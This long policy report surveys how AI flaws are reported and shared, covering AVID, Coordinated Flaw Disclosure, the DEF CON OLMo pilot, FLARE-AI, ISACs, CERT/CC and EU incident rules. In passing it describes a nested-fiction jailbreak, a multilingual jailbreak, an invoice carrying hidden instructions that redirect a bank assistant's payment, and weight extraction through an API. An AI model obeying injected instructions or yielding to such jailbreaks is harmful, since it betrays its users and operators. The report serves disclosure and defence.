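The CVE Program's own survey on AI flaws produced mixed answers, which is one reason for caution. Another is that AVID's list of 39 vulnerabilities lacks a clear definition of what counts as one. Sixteen describe attacks that are also ATLAS case studies. Another 17 concern events and controversies of the kind that the AI Incident Database collects, including a security robot that fell into a fountain and a deepfake of Ukraine's president. The remaining six cover bias in three language models and three problems with ChatGPT. A company that imported the list into its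 security software would get entries for both a fatal car accident and a compromised code library.

But the pause removes the layer that gave recurring failures a shared name. AVID has DanInTheWild test results for six models under six unrelated numbers: R0133, R0292, R0403, R0460, R0548 and R0647. Under the original design, a vulnerability entry could have connected them. Now a reader has to search for the test by name, which works only because the same scanner produced all six results.

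An agreed definition would not solve this problem either, because it would determine which failures count as vulnerabilities but not whether two reports describe the same one. The six models might fail the same test for different reasons, and a developer might fix one without learning anything about the others. AVID could group such reports provisionally under "failure mode", a term it already uses, and split or merge the groups as people learn more. Mann and Christey based CVE's level of detail on existing security tools, and AVID could base its own on garak's probes.

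AVID also needs to take more care with the numbers it has already assigned. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 13 vulnerabilities from 2022, ending with V013, but the current list ends at V012. The 2026 reports skip R0201 and R0252. When MITRE withdrew the false SQLite records, it left a notice under each number so that anyone who found an old reference could learn what had happened to the record.

### Where the 740 reports come from

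| Source of the report | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| garak scans and Inspect evaluations | 541 | 73% |
| Copies of CVE Records | 93 | 13% |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, apparently from 0DIN | 66 | 9% |
| Other flaws in AI products | 30 | 4% |
| Earlier reports on bias, ChatGPT and other models | 10 | 1% |

The 93 CVE copies, the 66 jailbreaks and prompt injections, the 30 product flaws and 88 scans of Kimi K2 add up to the 277 reports in Majumdar's announcement. If these were the reports in the release, CVE copies made up a third of it, and nearly all of the later growth came from running the same scanner on five more models.

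The scans are the most original part of the database because they contain measurements that CVE doesn't have. It is harder to tell who made them, because the Credits field is blank on the two Kimi K2 reports with the most failures. Reports from individual members of the public seem rare. Most of the new material comes from tools or from companies that already publish their findings elsewhere.

The CVE copies add little about each flaw, but collecting them could still be useful because CVE has no tag for AI. But the collection has large gaps. Apart from one flaw in a web browser, the copied records all date from before mid-April 2025 or from February 2026, so EchoLeak, which Microsoft disclosed in June 2025, is missing. Some copies seem out of place, such as one about a flaw in Microsoft accounts. Two reports on OpenClaw, R0241 and R0243, cite different CVE IDs but have the same title, so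 at least one title is probably wrong.

Majumdar promised a new release every one or two weeks. The newest entry on the list is from 17 March 2026, which suggests that AVID did not keep up this pace for long.

### How AVID differs from the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which records alleged harms and near-harms, is much larger than AVID. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. It still groups reports of the same incident under one number, whereas AVID's new reports stand alone.

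AVID and the AI Incident Database have different uses. A developer choosing a language model might use AVID to check for flaws such as BERT's tendency to favour certain pronouns for certain jobs, even if nobody has shown that this harmed anyone. A regulator investigating driverless cars needs to know who was hurt, where and by whose vehicle, and the AI Incident Database has fields for the date, the company that operated the system and the people harmed. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all of its incident records had these basic details, but that contributors filled in the optional classifications inconsistently.

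AVID's entries about accidents are its least useful, because the AI Incident Database covers them better. AVID's advantage is in naming specific models and measuring how they behave.

### Tools that export to AVID

The clearest evidence that others use AVID is in their software. garak's *Reporting hits* encourages users to send their findings to AVID and points to a program that builds the reports. Giskard's testing software for AI models labels the problems it finds with AVID categories by default, according to the company's older documentation (Giskard's *AVID*). VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Databases* includes AVID in an index for customers who want vulnerability data from many sources.

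Users can export a report in AVID's format without sending it to AVID. Dora and Majumdar mention in *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan* that users can also keep the structured results for their own purposes. On AVID's list, 511 reports have "garak" in their titles and none has "Giskard". Companies may therefore use the format more than is visible in the database, but outsiders can't count private reports.

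It is even harder to tell whether developers respond. The Kimi K2 reports have no field showing whether anyone told Moonshot AI about the failures, what the company replied or whether a later version does better. AVID originally planned to include mitigation techniques where they existed. Readers of entries copied from CVE can often use the CVE number to find a CVE Record that lists a fixed version. With a scan, they can only learn whether the developer has improved the model by running the test again.

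The scans also leave out the models that most people use. All six models that AVID scanned with garak have downloadable weights, which makes the results easier for others to check. The database covers ChatGPT and other hosted assistants mainly through individual jailbreaks and product flaws, so a company choosing between two of them could not use it to compare their failure rates on the same garak tests.

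## Coordinated Flaw Disclosure and FLARE-AI: two designs for reporting any AI flaw

AVID records that Kimi K2 failed a jailbreak test 60.9% of the time, but nobody has ruled on whether that rate breaks a promise its developer made. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), a process for making such rulings. Accepted reports would go on a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), a counterpart to CVE. FLARE-AI, a website launched in July 2026, helps with the earlier step of writing one report about any AI flaw and sending it to every organisation that should see it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face worked on both CFD and FLARE-AI.

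### Holding a developer to its model card

Under CFD, a flaw is a departure from the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, whereas CVE applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. The card has to state the model's intent (its purpose and expected performance) and its scope (its limits). The card for a malware detector might state that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs and misses 10% of malicious ones. The scope mainly lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. The card for a language model released without safeguards could put prompt injection out of scope.

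Cattell and colleagues want the card to cover the whole system. A language model might be able to write hate speech, which a filter around it then blocks. If the card says the filter works, hate speech that reaches a user is a flaw, even though everyone knew the model could produce it.

Suppose a customer finds that the malware detector missed 300 of 1,000 malicious files. The customer submits the files, the detector's answers and an argument that the results contradict the card. The company checks whether the data supports the argument, then whether the problem is in scope. It might reply that the customer tested mostly one rare type of malware, and that a fair sample would show the promised 10% miss rate. The customer can then appeal to an independent panel, which can ask for the company's data and examine it confidentially. CVE's Roots also hear disputes, but this panel would have to judge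 statistics, and sometimes ethical questions such as whether a model is politically biased.

After accepting a report, the system would keep the examples and rerun them periodically, because a flaw that disappears in one version of a model can return in the next.

People use general-purpose models for many things that no card mentions, so CFD would have a "common use" clause. Once enough people used a model for medical questions, for example, that use would become part of the card, and people could report flaws in it. The proposal does not say how many people would be enough. It suggests numbering the uses in a separate list, starting with CUE-001, but it has no comparable scheme for numbering flaws and no rule for deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw, so CFE was not a working counterpart to CVE.

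### Two days of testing at DEF CON

AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the DEF CON hacking conference, tried out CFD there in August 2024. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to filter out harmful requests and answers. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people produced 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

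The organisers had deliberately filled OLMo's model card with claims that the model could not meet. One was that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. One bad answer doesn't disprove a claim about a rate, so participants needed evidence of how often the model failed. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the report gave only one example of a known kind of failure.

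After half a day, the judges changed the rewards. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced $500 for showing that the card needed to change and $50 for a single prompt that violated it. The judges re-examined all the reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, then stopped accepting jailbreaks for the $50 reward. One security engineer found this frustrating but then collected more systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think the small rewards kept people like this engineer interested, although the rewards also encouraged participants to mass-produce jailbreaks.

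Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher, won the prize for the best single report by studying OLMo's model card instead of looking for more jailbreaks. The card claimed broad abilities and did not rule out legal advice. Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, including an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, and it invented their contents. The judges asked for 20 different prompts instead of the original eight, then added a warning to the card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and could not replace a qualified professional.

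That warning is useful to a lawyer who reads the card, but it didn't change the model, so OLMo could still invent laws. The organisers also hoped the reports would help improve later versions of both models. Some of the reports described jailbreaks the developers had not accounted for.

The reports also revealed a problem with the setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This second request made jailbreaks easier, and participants couldn't see it. The problem supports having a card for the whole system, since a card for either model alone would not have described how the two worked together.

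The pilot is much weaker evidence about the independent panel. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that such a panel mediated disputes at the event. But the judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner in assessing OLMo's safety, UL Research Institutes. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* describes the judges as playing the part of the company. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but McGregor and colleagues don't describe anyone overruling the judges. They also don't mention any CFE numbers, and they recommend putting future reports in a public database like the NVD. AI Village did publish the event's raw data, so other researchers can examine the prompts and answers.

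### Twelve ways to report a flaw

In March 2025, a larger group of researchers proposed standard flaw reports and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to pass them on to everyone affected (Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025)). FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build part of this proposal. Its developers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, examining most of them in 2025. The last column below shows how many kinds of information each system collects, such as the model involved, the harm and the steps to reproduce it.

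| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic, security form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google, AI security form | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
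| 0DIN (Mozilla) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| OECD, a proposed international standard | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

ATLAS has 53 fields and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven, but these counts exaggerate the difference in what they collect, since ATLAS covers 19 kinds of information and the Bugcrowd form covers 11. OpenAI's content form has about twice as many fields as its Bugcrowd form but covers fewer kinds of information. The comparison also ignores extra details that a person can put in a free-text box. FLARE-AI scores highest in the last column, but its developers chose the categories.

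The forms also omit details developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. On most forms, reporters give only the model's name or put the other details in a text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although this can determine how quickly a company has to act.

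The 12 systems also have different policies. Three accept anonymous reports, nine have a way to make a report public, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' chatbots may have to fill in four forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass such reports to their competitors.

Between June and August 2025, FLARE-AI's developers also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 university researchers. Most of the organisations were in North America and Europe. People who receive reports wanted more detail, while those who write them wanted shorter forms. Some security researchers tried the prototype on real flaws they had found earlier. In response, the developers added an "unknown" option for the model and separate severity ratings for individuals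 and society. Separate ratings help with flaws such as excessive flattery, which might seem minor in one conversation but could do serious harm across millions.

### From three questions to a file

The FLARE-AI paper gives an example of a finished report, about an attacker who used OpenAI's API to work out the secret final layer of weights in some of the company's models.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

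- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. In the example, the answers are yes, yes and no. The form then has questions about the attacker's goal and level of access. It skips these for a flaw that nobody could exploit deliberately.

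The first answer in the example is debatable, because the reporter discovered the flaw through testing and the only harm listed is the exposure of OpenAI's own secrets. Someone else might have answered no, which would have made this a vulnerability report instead of an incident report. The example also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected version, but according to its description, the attacker recovered the weights of two other models, ada and babbage. A structured form can require a version, but it can't ensure that the version matches the rest of the report.

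Only six fields are compulsory. Optional ones cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and plans for publication. FLARE-AI then produces a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information and links the labels to shared definitions. This lets another organisation's software interpret the file. FLARE-AI can also convert the report to formats that CERT/CC and AVID use.

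At the last step, the site suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. For this report, they could include OpenAI, a security coordinator and a public database. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it privately. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

### Who receives a FLARE-AI report

The paper describes automatic delivery to organisations chosen from among dozens. The launch version delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the reporter could send.

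CERT/CC is the clearest example of a working connection. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, its system for coordinating disclosure. CERT/CC staff review each report, contact the affected suppliers if necessary, and can issue CVE IDs. This could help when a flaw is in a model that many products use, because the person who finds it often doesn't know which products those are.

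Longpre and colleagues name MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborators, and write that several organisations they worked with have committed to connecting their systems. They don't specify which ones have promised to accept reports, and advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than responding to the reports submitted through it. AVID's parent organisation also advised on the design, and AVID is among the intended recipients.

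Neither the paper nor the launch announcement gives usage figures, such as the number of reports sent or flaws fixed as a result. The trials with security researchers tested whether people could fill in the form. FLARE-AI's developers leave it to later research to test whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

### A number for the report, not the flaw

FLARE-AI gives each report a long, random identifier. This improves on separate emails because OpenAI and CERT/CC could both quote the identifier and know that they were discussing the same report. But if a second person reports the same flaw, that report gets a different identifier, and FLARE-AI has no shared entry that connects the two.

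Security researchers raised this problem during the consultation. They expected many near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that compares meanings instead of exact words. The paper's list of major design changes doesn't include such a tool. It would be hard to add while FLARE-AI keeps no reports, since there would be no earlier reports to compare new ones with. But not storing reports has an advantage, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

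The identifier in the example is part of a web address on FLARE-AI's own site, and the address may not work if the site hasn't stored the report. A FLARE-AI report therefore depends on a recipient to give it a lasting identifier. CERT/CC could assign a CVE ID if the flaw counts as a vulnerability, and the AI Incident Database could assign an incident number if the report describes an event that caused harm. A report about a biased model that nobody has attacked, and that has not yet demonstrably harmed anyone, could easily get neither.

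A CFE entry would suit that model better because it would identify the flaw itself, once the developer or panel had accepted the report. Someone would first have to maintain the list and decide when two reports describe the same flaw.

### When developers write their own rules

An obvious weakness of CFD is that developers decide what to claim in their cards. A company can be proved wrong if it claims its model refuses 95% of toxic questions, so it risks much less by making no claim. OLMo's organisers wrote ambitious claims so that people could find flaws, but a company worried about lawsuits has good reasons to claim as little as possible.

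Precise claims have gaps too, because an average can be accurate even when a model handles questions about one group worse. Shea-Blymyer wonders whether the card should change if a model that refuses 95% of toxic questions overall refuses only 90% of those about left-handed people.

Cattell and colleagues' common use clause is a partial answer, since it would stop a company from ignoring medical questions just because its card doesn't mention them. The panel could also recommend publicising a serious problem that was out of scope. But the company usually has the best data on how people use its model, and nothing in the proposal forces it to share that data, publish a detailed card or accept the panel's decision. CFD would work better if large customers or regulators required all three.

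McGregor and colleagues discuss having developers list on a card only the uses for which they have evidence of safety, and treat all others as unsupported. Developers usually describe a model as suitable for almost anything, then exclude uses that turn out to be unsafe, as happened with legal advice. Listing only supported uses would tell customers more, but it could also let a developer dismiss reports about any use it had left out, so the common use clause would still be necessary.

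FLARE-AI avoids the problem at submission by accepting reports of any flaw, including violations of unwritten policies. But the developer that receives a report can apply its own rules, such as OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks, and FLARE-AI has no appeals panel. Its main protection is that other organisations can receive the same report, so they can know about a flaw even if the developer ignores it.

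### When anyone can report anything

Accepting every kind of flaw invites reports that aren't worth reading. At DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues compare the work of judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review, and the judges could talk to participants in person. Judging also took expertise in subjects such as law. From the second day, the judges accepted reports only in English because they had trouble assessing other languages. Yet Shea-Blymyer's first successful jailbreak had depended on switching between Japanese, Python code and Korean, so the rule excluded a type of attack that criminals could still use.

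FLARE-AI could multiply the number of reports that organisations have to read. If 200 people each sent a report to ten organisations, there would be 2,000 to read in total. Maintainers of ordinary software already struggle with false AI-written reports, and a program can easily fill in a form with six compulsory fields. The form's early questions help send a report to the right team, but they don't test whether it is true.

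The pilot had two defences that FLARE-AI lacks or can't easily copy. The organisers' servers recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. A FLARE-AI user tests a model elsewhere and chooses which evidence to upload. Bugcrowd, the bounty platform that handled the DEF CON reports, also tracks how often a person's past reports were valid, and McGregor and colleagues recommend using such a record to filter new ones. This filtering is harder when people can report anonymously, as FLARE-AI allows for good reasons.

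Stricter standards would exclude some of the people FLARE-AI is for. Shea-Blymyer could write 20 prompts and calculate how often each succeeded. Someone whose chatbot encouraged a delusion probably can't do that, but the developer should still hear about it. One solution is to accept a single example, labeled as such, and let a coordinator or the developer measure how often the failure happens. If CERT/CC measured it once and shared the result, ten companies wouldn't each have to start from scratch.

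Transluce, an outside evaluator, sorts flaws by how it will disclose them. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines to include the most severe jailbreaks, such as those that work for almost any dangerous request. It puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. FLARE-AI's question about bad intent sorts flaws much less precisely, because someone could misuse almost any jailbreak, whether it produces a rude joke or instructions for a weapon.

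In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, also expects a flood of minor reports and says a reporting scheme needs credible organisations behind it. A bill that three members of the US Congress introduced in June 2026 could provide one by requiring NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. The database could give matching reports a common number, which FLARE-AI doesn't do. But NIST already lacks the staff to analyse every CVE Record, and judging whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw would often take longer than scoring an ordinary bug.

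## Government and industry channels for sharing AI vulnerability information

Governments and companies run several channels for sharing reports of AI flaws. Most of the American ones are voluntary and confidential, while the European Union requires companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. The channels are easy to confuse because some deal with flaws in AI systems and others with attacks that use AI, or with ordinary software bugs that AI has found.

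### How a sharing centre works

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets companies warn one another about attacks. For example, a bank's AI assistant might read an invoice that contains hidden instructions and change the account a payment should go to. Even if staff stop the payment, other banks with similar assistants may get the same invoice, so the first bank can warn them through an ISAC. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), ISACs serve the owners and operators of infrastructure in sectors such as finance, water and healthcare.

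Typically, the bank is a member and sends the centre the invoice's text, what the assistant did and how staff noticed. Analysts at the centre remove the bank's name and customer details, compare the report with others and send a warning to the members. If only one bank in the country lets an assistant handle invoices, other members can still guess which bank it was. The analysts may then have to leave out the product as well, which makes the attack harder for other members to reproduce.

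The sender also decides how widely recipients may share the information, usually with the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Recipients may share amber information with people in their own organisations and with clients, but only those who need to know it. They may share green information within the wider security community, and anyone may publish information marked clear. A member who receives an amber warning therefore can't copy it into a public registry such as AVID without the sender's permission.

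The bank's lawyers might still object that warning competitors could look like collusion, or that a regulator could use the warning against the bank. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses both concerns. (The act is separate from the cybersecurity agency CISA, which has the same initials.) *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the act's protections from liability, antitrust law and regulatory enforcement, along with confidentiality for what a company shares.

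This protection covers some AI flaws more clearly than others. The act's definitions concern threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems and their data. The invoice attack fits these definitions because it altered a payment. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may not, for the same reason that it fits CVE poorly. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that companies will hesitate to disclose AI vulnerabilities if doing so exposes them to legal or reputational risk, and wants Congress to give companies clear legal authority to share this information.

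Congress has not settled the future of the existing act, which lapsed in 2025 and has since been extended only temporarily. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech.

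Some researchers doubt that the act has achieved much. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes a "stark mismatch" between Washington's enthusiasm for the act and the performance of its sharing programmes. The main government programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, automatically sends technical signs of attacks, called indicators, between computers. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators the programme shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Even with legal protection, companies also have to find sharing worth their time.

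### CISA's playbook

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on sharing information about the security of AI systems. The agency produced it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and foreign governments. JCDC members had rehearsed responses to attacks on AI in two tabletop exercises.

The playbook explains how to use the JCDC and creates no new database. According to ExecutiveGov, its checklist asks for a description of the incident or vulnerability, how someone detected it, and which AI systems and users it affects. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* adds that CISA wants reports of suspicious behaviour too, so a company can report before confirming an attack. Sharing is voluntary, and senders can restrict it with the Traffic Light Protocol.

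For the invoice attack, that checklist would give other banks a good start. A jailbreak report would also need an attack success rate and the other details that let someone repeat the test.

The playbook also depends on CISA having enough staff to read the reports and enough contacts to act on them. In February 2026 the agency was trying to rebuild its depleted staff, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and was developing a replacement for the framework that had governed its meetings with infrastructure companies since 2006. In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA is not part of it, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could struggle without the agency.

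### The AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

Seven months later, the government's centre still existed only as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters in February 2026 that officials had "a couple of different options" and no timeline. The government does not appear to have opened the centre since. A private organisation in Florida has used the same name. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced an "AI-ISAC" in October 2025, run by an association of sharing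 organisations. Companies looking for the government's centre may find this one instead.

It is also unclear how much of the centre's work would concern flaws in AI. Cybersecurity Dive expects it to help warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Phishing and malware attack ordinary targets, even if the attacker used AI, and existing ISACs deal with them.

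That overlap is the main argument against a new centre. The IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centres that companies have already joined. The IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has an interest in this, but Andersen also said the government didn't want to duplicate private groups. The argument for a separate centre is that a flaw in one widely used model can affect banks, hospitals and water companies at once, and no single industry's ISAC would see all the reports.

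Whichever arrangement the government picks, the developers of the large models would have to take part, because they can see how thousands of customers use a model and so have evidence that nobody else has. CNAS (2026), another think tank, describes a largely automated cyberattack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring, and uses it to argue that AI companies and the government need to share more information. A banking ISAC would have seen at most the attack's effects on its own members.

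### CERT/CC and its growing queue

CERT/CC, which wrote the 2019 note on Cylance, is the most established American channel for flaws in AI products. Anyone can report a flaw through its VINCE system. Its staff then bring the affected suppliers into a private discussion, agree on a disclosure date and often publish a numbered note. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the AI Security Incident Response Team, a specialist group at the same institute as CERT/CC, helps review the flaws that FLARE-AI forwards.

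CERT/CC's coordination process works well for a flaw in hardware or code that several suppliers share. In January 2024, its note VU#446598 described a flaw in graphics chips from several companies that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory. That data could include a language model's answer to another user. CERT/CC had begun coordinating the disclosure in September 2023, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2023-4969.

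It is harder to confirm that a jailbreak has been fixed. In April 2025 CERT/CC published VU#667211, a note about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. One asked the chatbot to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside it where no safety rules applied. The note gave both jailbreaks a public identifier, which most jailbreaks don't get. But CERT/CC could report only that suppliers might have changed their services, so readers couldn't learn which chatbots were still vulnerable or how often the jailbreaks worked.

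CERT/CC can publish such notes partly because it defines a vulnerability broadly. The definition that Spring and colleagues quote nearly matches the second half of the CVE definition, which covers security policies, but omits the first half, which covers confidentiality, integrity and availability.

In its published lessons, CERT/CC treats AI as less exceptional than many people do. Its list of difficulties in coordinated disclosure began as an analysis of internet-connected devices. The staff later found that many of the same difficulties affected other new kinds of networked system, so they rewrote the list and tagged each item with the systems, such as AI, that it affects most. This approach is reasonable for the problem of tracing one component through many suppliers' products, which applies to a language model much as it does to the software in a camera, but a model flaw that appears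 in 3% of attempts has no such close parallel in a camera.

CERT/CC's job became much larger in July 2026, when the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover, and chose VINCE as its intake. Like the CVE pilot for AI companies, Gold Eagle mostly covers bugs in ordinary software. It is meant to check reports, remove duplicates and get the most urgent fixes to the companies that need them. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to do this. According to the article, reports could wait weeks or months. A jailbreak reported through FLARE-AI could wait behind many memory bugs unless CERT/CC keeps separate staff for AI flaws.

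Under the plan, automation and AI would sort incoming reports before CERT/CC's analysts see them. This sorting should work better for memory bugs, which a program can test by running the code, than for jailbreaks of hosted chatbots.

### Bills that would have widened the NVD and CVE

In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have required NIST to update the NVD, and CISA to update the CVE program, to cover AI security vulnerabilities, or to develop a new process for tracking them. It would also have created a public database of security and safety incidents that companies chose to report.

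A narrower House bill that September, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had NIST add AI security vulnerabilities to the NVD and study whether the country needed voluntary reporting of serious incidents. The House science committee approved it, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Senate bill was better designed because it included the CVE program. The NVD only describes flaws that already have CVE IDs, so a requirement to "add" AI flaws to it would have achieved little for those without IDs. Neither bill would have settled when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw. NIST would also have taken on the extra work shortly before it stopped analysing most ordinary records.

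Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for building on CVE instead of creating a new system, because companies' tools already use CVE. The company thinks the CVE program will have to widen its scope, because it has traditionally left out harmful files such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The current CVE rules exclude less, since they let a numbering authority treat a maliciously modified product as vulnerable. A poisoned dataset that belongs to no product would still be hard to assign a CVE number to.

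### MITRE's incident sharing

MITRE started its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, including an accident that involved no attacker (MITRE, 2024). MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community, whose members receive anonymised data about incidents at other organisations. ATLAS gives members a common vocabulary.

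Granting membership in return for a submission gives companies a reason to contribute, which legal protection alone doesn't. The rule also excludes people who have studied AI failures but have no incident of their own to report. A university researcher could submit someone else's incident but might not qualify for membership.

MITRE compares the scheme to one it runs for aviation, in which airlines share safety data to find hazards before they cause accidents. Airlines fly similar aircraft under similar rules, so a near miss at one is clearly relevant to the others. It is harder to tell whether a failure in one company's customer-service chatbot matters to a company whose chatbot uses a different model and different instructions, especially if anonymising the report removes the model's name.

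MITRE doesn't seem to have published a count of submissions or members since the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether members receive incident reports regularly or hardly at all.

### The agreement among frontier developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which they share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning; threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break in; and worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

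The Frontier Model Forum's channel is the only one of these built mainly for model behavior, and it explicitly covers jailbreaks. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy may still share them with competitors through the Forum. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and used what they learned to improve their safeguards. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous research in biology and cybersecurity.

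The update gives no number of jailbreaks shared or repaired, and no example of a safeguard that changed as a result. The claim of success is plausible because the companies face the same attackers and a jailbreak for one model often works on another. But the Forum is describing its own work, and its members fund it. It could report how many of the shared jailbreaks worked on more than one company's model, and how long members took to reduce the jailbreaks' success rates. These figures would reveal very little to attackers.

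The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This matters most for developers of downloadable models, whose users can't rely on a filter on the developer's servers. Another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has proposed a broader channel. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the group has more than 120 members, and *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes its planned Shared AI Findings Exchange. The exchange could reach far more of the companies that use AI agents, but secrets are harder to keep in such a large group.

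### Compulsory reports in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires two sets of companies to report "serious incidents". The term covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, to report incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a disruption of infrastructure. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on.

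Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines similar to those for high-risk systems. It also sets a five-day deadline for serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

These duties cover incidents, so most of the flaws in a registry would never reach the authorities. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a model give instructions for making a poison and tells only the developer, no harm has occurred and the developer has nothing to report under these rules. If someone then uses the instructions to poison a person and the developer learns of the connection, it would have to report the incident. A biased hiring model could be reportable much sooner, because unlawful discrimination breaches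 a fundamental right even if no one is physically hurt.

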